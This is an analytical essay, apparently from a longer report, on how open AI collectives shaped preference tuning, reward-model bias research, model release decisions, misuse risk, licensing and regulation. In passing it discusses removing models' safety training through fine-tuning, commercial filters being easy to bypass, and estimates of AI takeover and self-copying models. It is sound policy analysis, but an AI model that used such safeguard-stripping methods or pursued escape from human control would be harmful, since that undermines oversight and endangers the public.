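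The researchers tried to remove the bias by balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in the training data. After this change, the reward model for the human-rated data was only 52.6% accurate, barely better than guessing, so it had apparently learned little from those preferences besides length.

These experiments required training models repeatedly and reading the reward scores, which an outsider could not have done through a chatbot. Volunteers share the credit with companies, because Singhal's team used software maintained by Hugging Face, a memory-saving method from Microsoft and weights from Meta.

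### Did open tools pull newcomers towards RLHF?

One objection is that ready-made tools drew newcomers to preference tuning because it was convenient, and away from less developed approaches to alignment. Castricato's interview with Interconnects gives some reason to worry, since it suggests that the tools made tuning much easier to do than to understand. He said he had heard many times of people new to RLHF adding a safety dataset to their training without examining it. He had also trained several models on the same preferences, removing a different random 10% for each. He could see that the models behaved differently but could hardly ever tell which of the missing examples was responsible.

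EleutherAI's post on alignment described the field as too immature for anyone to commit to one grand strategy. Most of the group's recent effort had gone into interpretability, but it also wanted to study value specification, or how to tell an AI system what to value when the system might interfere with the mechanism that corrects it. The group was building a test environment for this work based on Minetest, an open-source game similar to Minecraft.

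EleutherAI was also interested in eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when its answers would otherwise leave it out. Its other topics included hardware security and theories of how models handle a world that does not fit their assumptions. None of the topics was preference tuning, and the closest was a plan to test proposed alignment methods in practice, including some it expected to fail eventually. RLHF work had already moved to CarperAI, and EleutherAI preferred projects that it was especially well equipped for or that others were neglecting.

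The projects offered to newcomers in 2026 fit this agenda. EleutherAI listed nine under interpretability, on subjects ranging from reasoning models that get the right answer for the wrong reason to models of galaxies. None develops a preference-tuning method. Two use Pythia models or close relatives. One of these studies whether the order of a model's training text affects how it picks up hidden preferences from another model's output, and it depends on EleutherAI's records of which text each model was trained on and when.

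ChatGPT probably did more than any software library to interest people in RLHF, since demand for the trlX library took off only after ChatGPT's release. No available count shows that researchers abandoned other approaches because of the tools. It is easier to see that researchers have converged on the same materials. Studies of preference tuning repeatedly use OpenAI's summarisation data, Pythia or Llama models, and reward models that rank highly on RewardBench, a public test of how well reward models pick the better answer. Because they rely on the same materials, researchers asking different questions may miss the same problems.

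### Whose values the models learn

Many teams tuned open models to the same preferences, though anyone can tune them to different ones. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) studied four chat models with 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 Chat learned from human comparisons that Meta kept private. The other three, including Zephyr, learned from GPT-4's preferences, so open tuning in this case relied on a single commercial model instead of many human judges.

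The researchers used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and another guesses a secret word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English, and the models had to guess the word from the hints. Accuracy differed between the dialects by about 1 percentage point before tuning and by as much as 17.1 points afterwards. Tuning raised accuracy for all three dialects, but most for American English. In one Mistral model, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian.

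Most of the gap came from supervised fine-tuning, and preference tuning added much less. The researchers could separate the two effects for models whose developers had released intermediate versions, but not for Llama 2 Chat, because Meta had published only the base and final versions.

Ryan and colleagues also gave the models 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. After tuning, the models' answers moved closer to American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. More encouragingly, several models improved in languages their developers had not targeted, partly because 13% of one model's training data was accidentally non-English. OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote about 11,000 of those non-English examples, or 7%. Most of the rest were ChatGPT conversations that users had shared.

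Researchers can examine such preferences more directly in reward models. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) audited seven open reward models, three from OpenAssistant. Elle had each model score every possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion surveys, turned the scores for each question into a distribution of opinions, and compared it with those of 60 groups of respondents. The models varied in how closely they matched the public overall, but they tended to favour the same groups. They agreed most with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Asking a model to take another group's point of view did not remove its bias.

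OpenAssistant's larger Pythia reward model came closest to the overall opinions in a separate dataset, scoring 0.930 out of 1. However, a high score does not necessarily mean that a model represents anyone's views. A reward model that gives every answer a similar score produces an even spread of opinions, which can resemble a divided public. Comparisons between groups are more informative.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten leading open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies, up to 256,000 per model, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The scores differed widely, even between models from the same developer. The models also gave low scores to references to some groups, including Black people, Jews and gay people, possibly as a side effect of training against harmful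 text. The researchers wrote that no major company or non-profit laboratory had openly released a reward model, overlooking the ones OpenAssistant had published in 2023.

Part of the disagreement came from the base models. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preferences, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom".

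In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) confirmed this pattern with 54 versions of the question. Reward models built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. The base models already differed in the same way. When the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference was surprisingly durable. They concluded that choosing a base model means choosing values as well as performance. A volunteer group that collects its own preference data may still inherit some preferences from Google's or Meta's base models.

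A good benchmark score does not rule out such problems. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compares social bias with RewardBench scores across 27 reward models and preference-tuned models. Among the five it examines most closely, which scored between 83.2 and 95.0, a higher score did not reliably mean less bias.

### Direct Principle Feedback

A different approach leaves some choices to whoever runs the model. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to avoid any subject it was told to avoid. For example, a chatbot for applicants to British universities should not discuss American ones. This is difficult because naming a subject in the instructions makes a model more likely to mention it.

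Researchers from SynthLabs, EleutherAI and elsewhere based Direct Principle Feedback on Anthropic's Constitutional AI. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, then trains on the improved versions. It then writes new answers, which a person or another model ranks for preference tuning. Direct Principle Feedback skips the ranking and runs DPO on each original answer and its rewrite, treating the original as rejected and the rewrite as chosen. Because the two answers differ mainly in whether they follow the principle, they give the model a clearer training signal than two unrelated answers would.

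The team generated 162,000 conversations and used them to tune OpenHermes models. The figures below show how often each model mentioned the unwanted subject in test conversations.

| Model | Not told to avoid it | Told to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B with Direct Principle Feedback | 34% | 15% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

When told to avoid a subject, the tuned model did almost as well as GPT-4. It otherwise behaved as before, so the training had taught it to follow the instruction rather than to avoid particular subjects. But the test was narrow, because its conversations came from the same process as the training data, with different pairs of subjects, and GPT-4 did most of the judging.

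The project also shows how much this kind of originality depended on others. GPT-4 suggested the subjects, and a model derived from Llama 2 wrote the conversations. Meta's licence allowed the team to use these conversations to tune only other Llama 2 models. Generating the final dataset took about 2,000 GPU-hours, after 20,000 to 30,000 hours of prototyping. The team tried ILQL, which CarperAI had once promoted, but could not get it to work. Another group that was reproducing Constitutional AI used the same kind of pairs at about the same time as Castricato's team.

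Letting the person who deploys a model set its limits is similar to Nous Research's aim of models that follow their users' values. This approach allows more variety than a single set of preferences, but it gives no say to people who are affected by a chatbot and do not write its instructions.

### Faster progress in capabilities

Critics can also object that tools built for alignment made AI more capable and so left less time to make it safe. Preference tuning makes a model more useful, and CarperAI had promoted its planned model to startups as well as academics. Even Pythia, which EleutherAI built for science, contributed to faster training. Biderman and colleagues found that small models could learn from much larger batches of text than developers normally used, which let the team spread training over more GPUs and finish up to ten times sooner.

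EleutherAI's main reply was that its models were too far behind the frontier to make much difference. This argument is stronger for models than for methods. OpenAI and Anthropic already had RLHF and gained little from seeing others reproduce it, but OpenAI adopted YaRN, a technique for handling longer inputs that EleutherAI researchers helped invent. The tools probably helped companies trying to catch up more than they helped the leading labs, though nobody has measured by how much.

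EleutherAI also said it would pursue a project only if it believed the work would not increase existential risk overall, and that it would check this even for projects that seemed purely about understanding AI. The rule is sensible, but the people applying it also wanted to do the research.

### Could company interfaces have served as well?

Many supporters of open models doubt that better access to laboratories' own models would have met outside researchers' needs. In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports their conclusion that openness can improve safety by allowing independent scrutiny, letting many groups develop safeguards, and involving people from different cultures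 in oversight.

The participants cited Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of tools for examining the inside of its Gemma models, which outsiders could use only because they had the models' weights. They also said that when a company runs a content filter as a closed service, developers often cannot see the probability behind each decision, so they cannot calculate some standard measures of the filter's accuracy.

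These proceedings record the views of a group already inclined towards openness. The year before, Mozilla and Columbia had coordinated a letter that called openness "an antidote not a poison", and the contributors to the proceedings included people from EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Meta and Mistral. But the contributors acknowledged that open research had not yet produced much of the diversity they hoped for. Safety tests in many languages were scarce, and the communities most affected by AI's harms had too few ways to take part.

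In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue that the openness required depends on the research question. One example from a closed model is enough to show that a behaviour is possible. Measuring how often it happens is less reliable because the company may change the model. Between March and June 2023, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60%. The company may also add hidden instructions and filters, so a researcher cannot tell whether these or the language model itself caused a result.

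Companies could fix much of this by keeping old versions available and letting researchers use a model without the additions. Michaelov and colleagues, one of whom works at EleutherAI, knew of no company that offered the necessary guarantees. A laboratory could also let outsiders query its reward models, which would have been enough for Elle's audit. Studying a model's internal workings requires its weights, and sometimes its training data and code, as in Pythia's case studies.

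Even with access to open weights, researchers who want to know how ChatGPT or Claude behaves still have to test those models, because a 7-billion-parameter open model may not share the faults of a much larger commercial one. Michaelov and colleagues cite surveys showing that researchers often work with closed models and, in many cases, increasingly rely on them, though there appears to be no separate count for safety papers.

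## Misuse risk, licences and the decision to release

Researchers who want to examine a model's internal workings need its weights, but once a group publishes the weights, anyone can download them. Connor Leahy faced this problem before he co-founded EleutherAI. In 2019, as an undergraduate in Munich, he announced that he had replicated GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version. He planned to publish the weights but decided against it after talking to OpenAI and others.

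His decision went against custom. AI researchers routinely upload the models behind their papers so that others can check the results, as Shevlane explains in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews. The field therefore shares models as if they were scientific findings, although people can use a model immediately.

### The 2021 case for release

By 2021 Leahy's new group, EleutherAI, was releasing models and published its reasons. It argued first that important safety research needs large trained models, partly because some abilities worth studying appear only at larger sizes. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so models of that size seemed safe enough to study before more dangerous ones arrived.

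EleutherAI's second argument was that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 came when OpenAI published the paper. The paper showed that a simple design would work if someone paid to make it bigger, and several companies were already doing so. EleutherAI also expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm. It thought nobody could keep the technology from these actors, so withholding models would mainly restrict everyone else.

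EleutherAI's third argument, about propaganda, was that cheap troll farms already existed and society would need defences against them whether or not the group released a model. EleutherAI compared language models to Photoshop, which nobody had banned even though people could fake pictures with it.

EleutherAI said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because "no one could know" what it might be capable of.

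### How the arguments held up

The first argument has held up well for small and medium-sized models, as Pythia's use in research shows. The evidence for releasing the largest ones is weaker. A commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* reported little sign that safety researchers had used the full DeepSeek V3 and R1 models, and said they were using versions with 8 or 32 billion parameters. Greenblatt replied that people did use a 70-billion-parameter Llama and would probably move to larger models.

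The second argument was right about well-funded organisations. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a 2023 statement to a US Senate forum, Biderman noted that only the smallest of the five largest public language models came from the United States. The others came from the United Arab Emirates, France, China and Russia. But EleutherAI had reasoned that if volunteers with donated hardware could build a GPT-3, "just about anyone can". Its volunteers stopped at 20 billion parameters. People without a large budget had to wait for someone else to publish a model of that size, so a release did give them something new.

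The assumption that dangerous actors can train their own models fails for at least one kind of harm, the making of sexual images of people without their consent. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) examines this harm. The perpetrators are typically individuals or online groups who target public figures or people they know. Few could train an image model, but many can use one that someone else has released.

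The argument about propaganda is harder to judge because the disinformation study that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed contained no evidence on how much open models added to the existing problem. Withholding a model does not itself build defences, as EleutherAI argued, but the delay can give others time to build them.

The limit of a quadrillion parameters is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3. Even Moonshot's Kimi K3 is only 16 times the size of GPT-3, so the limit has never stopped a release. Size is also a poor guide to danger, since small models can now do things that GPT-3 could not. EleutherAI's underlying reason for the limit, that people should have some experience of a model's abilities before anyone releases it irrevocably, has held up better.

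DeepSeek adopted a more precise version on 3 December 2026. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), the company will compare each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If a model is weaker than the best open-weight model, DeepSeek may release it after ordinary safety tests. A model that equals or beats the best open-weight model needs further analysis and approval from an internal ethics committee. If it also matches the best closed models, DeepSeek must show that the remaining risk is comfortably below its limits. The company tests its models without the filters it uses on its own website, because people who download the weights do not get those filters.

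Each new open model loosens this standard by raising the level that the next one has to exceed. The committee consists of DeepSeek's own staff, although it can invite outside experts.

### Conjecture changes the default

Leahy and Sid Black took a more cautious approach when they started Conjecture in 2022. Conjecture announced that it would not publish its models by default. It said that it was not rejecting EleutherAI's approach, and that EleutherAI had never had a policy of releasing everything. Conjecture still believed that the danger of large language models came mainly from the knowledge that they were possible.

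Conjecture's staff would now need a reason to publish their work rather than a reason to withhold it. The company thought this would make them consider the work's long-term effects first, when they might otherwise have to attempt "retroactive damage control". A volunteer group that recruits by working in public would find such a rule hard to adopt.

### What the collectives added

The tools that collectives built for preference tuning can also weaken a model's refusals. To judge how much this matters, researchers estimate marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues, who included two EleutherAI staff members, proposed six steps for assessing it. An analyst names the threat and the likely perpetrators, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk,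 considers how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties.

They checked seven published studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. Those six had not shown that open models increased the harms they described, though the harms themselves were not necessarily small. They also worked through two cases themselves, rating the marginal risk as low for finding software vulnerabilities and considerable for non-consensual sexual images.

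EleutherAI's base weights did add to the risk of misuse. GPT-J was much more capable than GPT-2, the best comparable model people could previously download from OpenAI. OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused its newer model, GPT-3. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, later a founder of OpenAssistant, fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from a 4chan message board notorious for racism and had bots post thousands of messages there. Hugging Face then blocked downloads of his model. A year later the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a paid chatbot for writing scam emails, which was said to run on GPT-J. By then criminals could have used Meta's models instead, so EleutherAI's weights added to the risk only for a short time.

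Tuning software contains no dangerous knowledge, and EleutherAI's base models had no trained refusals to weaken. The software increased misuse risk mainly by helping less skilled people alter models that companies had tuned. Any one program made little difference, because Hugging Face, Microsoft and others offered alternatives, but together these programs made tuning much easier. The marginal-risk test can miss this combined effect, because if twenty groups each release a similar tool, each group can truthfully say that its own added almost nothing.

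OpenAssistant's preference data probably added the least misuse risk, since it consists of ordinary, moderated conversations and Alpaca had already shown how cheaply anyone could generate training examples. Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons carry more risk because someone could reverse the preference labels to train a harmful model, but they came from a frontier laboratory rather than a volunteer collective.

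The best-documented harm connected to a collective's work involves images and has little to do with preference tuning. Stability AI trained its image generator on LAION's data, and people have used open image generators to make sexual images of real people. In December 2023 Stanford researchers also found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION's largest dataset. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024.

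### Where the danger might outweigh the benefits

The models of 2021 are a poor guide to what stronger models might do. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues accepted in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that open-source release had brought large net benefits so far. But they argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release, at least at first, because they might help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

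Seger and colleagues also questioned the usual defence of open-source software, that publishing code helps defenders more than attackers. Flaws in a model are harder to find and correct than flaws in code, and an attacker can disable the model's safeguards. They suggested releasing models in stages or giving researchers and auditors special access, and wanted governments to enforce safety rules when the stakes were high enough.

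EleutherAI sets its own limit on what it will release, so it agrees with its critics that some models are too dangerous to release. They disagree about when a model becomes too dangerous and whether restricted access is a good substitute. Biderman told the Senate forum that safety filters on commercial models were easy to get around and made models look safer than they were. Michaelov and colleagues found that companies have not offered researchers the guarantees that would make restricted access dependable.

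Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. He assumed that such models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. A rise of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total implies a rise of about 0.3 points or some chance of a worse pandemic.

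He still thought releasing the models would probably do more good than harm. He put the chance that AI systems eventually take control from humans at roughly 30%, and expected about 20% of people, or 1.6 billion out of 8 billion, to die from AI takeover and other causes. Open weights could reduce this danger by helping outside safety researchers and raising public awareness of what AI can do. On his figures, a year of open release would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the expected death toll by one part in 16,000.

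The required reduction is small because Greenblatt's estimate of future deaths is so large. Someone who thinks takeover is very unlikely, or that outside research hardly affects it, would reach the opposite conclusion from the same estimate of bioterrorism. Greenblatt called the benefits uncertain and would not campaign for such releases. He also said the benefits would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access. He thought open release would probably become harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help.

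Open models have moved closer to the frontier. In July 2026 Lawfare reported that two independent indexes ranked Kimi K3 second and third among all models. The low rating that Kapoor and colleagues gave to vulnerability detection also reflects conditions in 2024, and they assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a new model with the tools people already have.

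Researchers have found it easier to count modified models than to measure the harm they do. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) covers January 2024 to March 2026 and reports 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed safety training, plus 8,164 repackaged copies. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen each account for roughly three in ten of the modified models, and Google's Gemma and Mistral's models for much of the rest. The collectives' base models are not among the main sources.

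The company also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended such models. It classified a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), counted 11,598 modified models by March 2025 using a different definition, so the two totals do not show a trend. Neither count measures how many people were harmed or shows whether the users could have done the same things with other tools.

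### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

EleutherAI has also worked on reducing the risk. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model could stay safe after release if it had never learned dangerous facts. The team came mainly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Developers usually train a model on everything and then teach it to refuse certain requests. The model still has the knowledge, however, and earlier safeguards had failed after a few hundred steps of further training or fewer.

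The researchers used biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They built a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents and checked every document in their training data against it. About 91% passed without further review. In the full version of the filter, a small language model then classifies each remaining document as one to keep or remove, so that texts aren't removed merely for mentioning pathogens. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

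The team then trained several models from scratch, including one on unfiltered data. Each used Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter design and was trained on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest filtering, the team skipped the second check and removed every document the word list caught, which was 8% to 9% of the total.

The standard test of what the models knew has four answers per question, so guessing should score 25%, but the team found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, leaving 868. In a second version, the model did not see the choices together, and the researchers checked which answer it assigned the highest probability.

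On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance, with no apparent loss of general knowledge or common sense. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

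Filtering does not help when somebody supplies the missing information. The filtered models did well on questions when given a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document might not need the model much.

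Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien's team suspects this is because explaining a laboratory technique requires precise facts that appear in few documents, whereas being rude or compliant requires no particular knowledge.

The researchers acknowledge that ten thousand training steps is not much for a determined attacker. They hope that good training material will be harder to get than computing power, since the documents and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. The group, which had once argued for releasing weights, published its models but withheld the text it had filtered out. The models were weak for their size, and the experiment does not show how well filtering would work on a much larger model.

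For most volunteer teams, the greater difficulty is that filtering has to happen before the base model is trained. A group that tunes Llama or Qwen cannot filter the data that Meta or Alibaba already trained it on. Greenblatt guessed that filtering might cut the risk from open models by a factor of two or three, but the companies that build those models would have to do it.

### Permissive and restrictive licences

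The collectives could also set legal conditions, but EleutherAI mostly chose not to. It released GPT-Neo under the MIT licence, and GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B under Apache 2.0. Both licences allow almost any use if people keep the copyright notice, and Apache 2.0 also grants patent rights.

This follows the tradition of open-source software. The non-profit Open Source Initiative maintains the Open Source Definition, which it adapted in 1998 from the Debian project's rules. A licence does not qualify as open source if it discriminates against any person or field of work. The definition's examples of uses that an author may not forbid are business and genetic research.

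BigScience deliberately broke with the Open Source Definition's rule against restricting how software is used. Its licence for BLOOM bans a list of uses, including giving medical advice and spreading false information to harm others. Anyone who shares a modified version has to pass the restrictions on. BLOOM is therefore not open source by that definition, even though BigScience published far more about the model's training than most companies do about theirs.

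Biderman objected that a developer cannot know in advance what will be acceptable in every setting. A blanket ban on medical advice could affect a clinic that checks every answer as well as a fraudulent website. Kapoor and colleagues noted that malicious users can ignore such terms. A licence can still deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but BigScience never became a legal entity, so it is unclear who would sue.

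Companies have nevertheless moved towards BigScience's approach. Longpre and colleagues found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with unrestricted licences account for a shrinking share of downloads on Hugging Face, and that licences with acceptable-use policies have mostly replaced them. The Open Source Initiative kept its position when it published a separate definition of open source AI in October 2024. It listed Pythia among the models that met the definition and said that BLOOM probably would if its licence changed.

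Meta's original LLaMA licence was stricter, since it allowed only non-commercial research. Within about a week of the February 2023 release, someone had shared the weights publicly, and after that the licence restrained only people who chose to obey it. OpenAssistant obeyed it and, as with StableVicuna, people could use its LLaMA models only if they had Meta's original files. It also tuned Pythia to give businesses a model they could use, but that version did much worse on OpenAI Evals, so businesses that followed the licence had to settle for lower quality.

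### The fight over exporting encryption

People who oppose controls on open models often cite the American dispute over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. Export rules required permission from the State Department, which refused, so he sued. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) describes how a federal appeals court ruled in Bernstein's favour because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, as mathematicians use equations.

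The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the court could rule again. The opinion has no legal force, but other courts adopted its reasoning. In 2001 one of them agreed that a program for decoding DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

Rozenshtein argues that model weights differ from source code because people cannot read them. During the encryption dispute, supporters of the program PGP printed its source code as a book so that they could export it legally. At 1,000 numbers a page, GPT-NeoX-20B would fill 20 million pages, and a reader would learn nothing from them. On this reasoning, US free-speech law would probably protect trlX's code and OpenAssistant's conversations better than EleutherAI's weights. Courts have not settled the matter, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model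 Weights*, still called it unclear in October.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government said it feared that people would use the models to find and exploit software flaws. EFF, the digital-rights group that had represented Bernstein, replied that restricting access to AI models raises the same free-speech concerns as restricting encryption did, but accepted that serious security risks might justify limited rules.

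Those two models were closed. US export rules make an exception for widely distributed software, as a Harvard Law Review essay on the case explains. A January 2025 control on model weights also exempted published weights, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the whole rule. Because of these exemptions, a company faced tighter export limits if it kept its model behind an interface, where it could watch for misuse, than if it published the weights.

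In July 2026 Lawfare cited an Axios report that leading AI companies or their allies were lobbying for a ban on open-weight models. Nvidia organised a letter against restrictions. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign but said it opposed a ban, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026).

The encryption precedent is weaker in practice than its supporters suggest, because building a frontier model from a published paper is extremely expensive. A competent programmer abroad could write an encryption program from a paper, so controlling the code achieved little. Governments could restrict access to unpublished weights more effectively, although nobody can do much once the weights are public.

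### What the law asks of small developers

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has placed duties on companies and groups that provide general-purpose models, with partial exemptions for open releases. A provider that publishes its weights under a free and open licence does not have to prepare technical documents for regulators and customers, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

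Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a research-only licence like LLaMA's does not count as open. The guidelines do allow narrow, proportionate restrictions for safety, which is closer to BigScience's view than to the Open Source Definition.

The guidelines generally apply the rules for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10²³ operations. By the usual estimate, GPT-NeoX-20B took about 6 × 10²² and the largest Pythia model about 2 × 10²², both below that threshold. BLOOM, at about 4 × 10²³, is above it.

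People who modify someone else's model are usually exempt from these duties too. They become providers only if their changes use more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. Even if its processors had run at their full theoretical speed, Nous Research's largest Hermes 4 run would have used less than a twentieth of that threshold. Anyone who puts a chatbot online still has to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

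American state laws have higher thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on the largest developers. Neither law exempts a model because its weights are open, but EleutherAI's budget is far below $500 million, and training its largest model took less than a thousandth of the computation in California's threshold.

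These laws therefore put most of the responsibility on those who train large base models. Most people who later remove the safeguards are far below every threshold, and 61% of those 10a Labs identified had published only one modified model. General criminal law still applies to what they and their users do. Otherwise, much depends on the websites that host the files. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that only about 17% of the modified models on Hugging Face carried the site's content warning.
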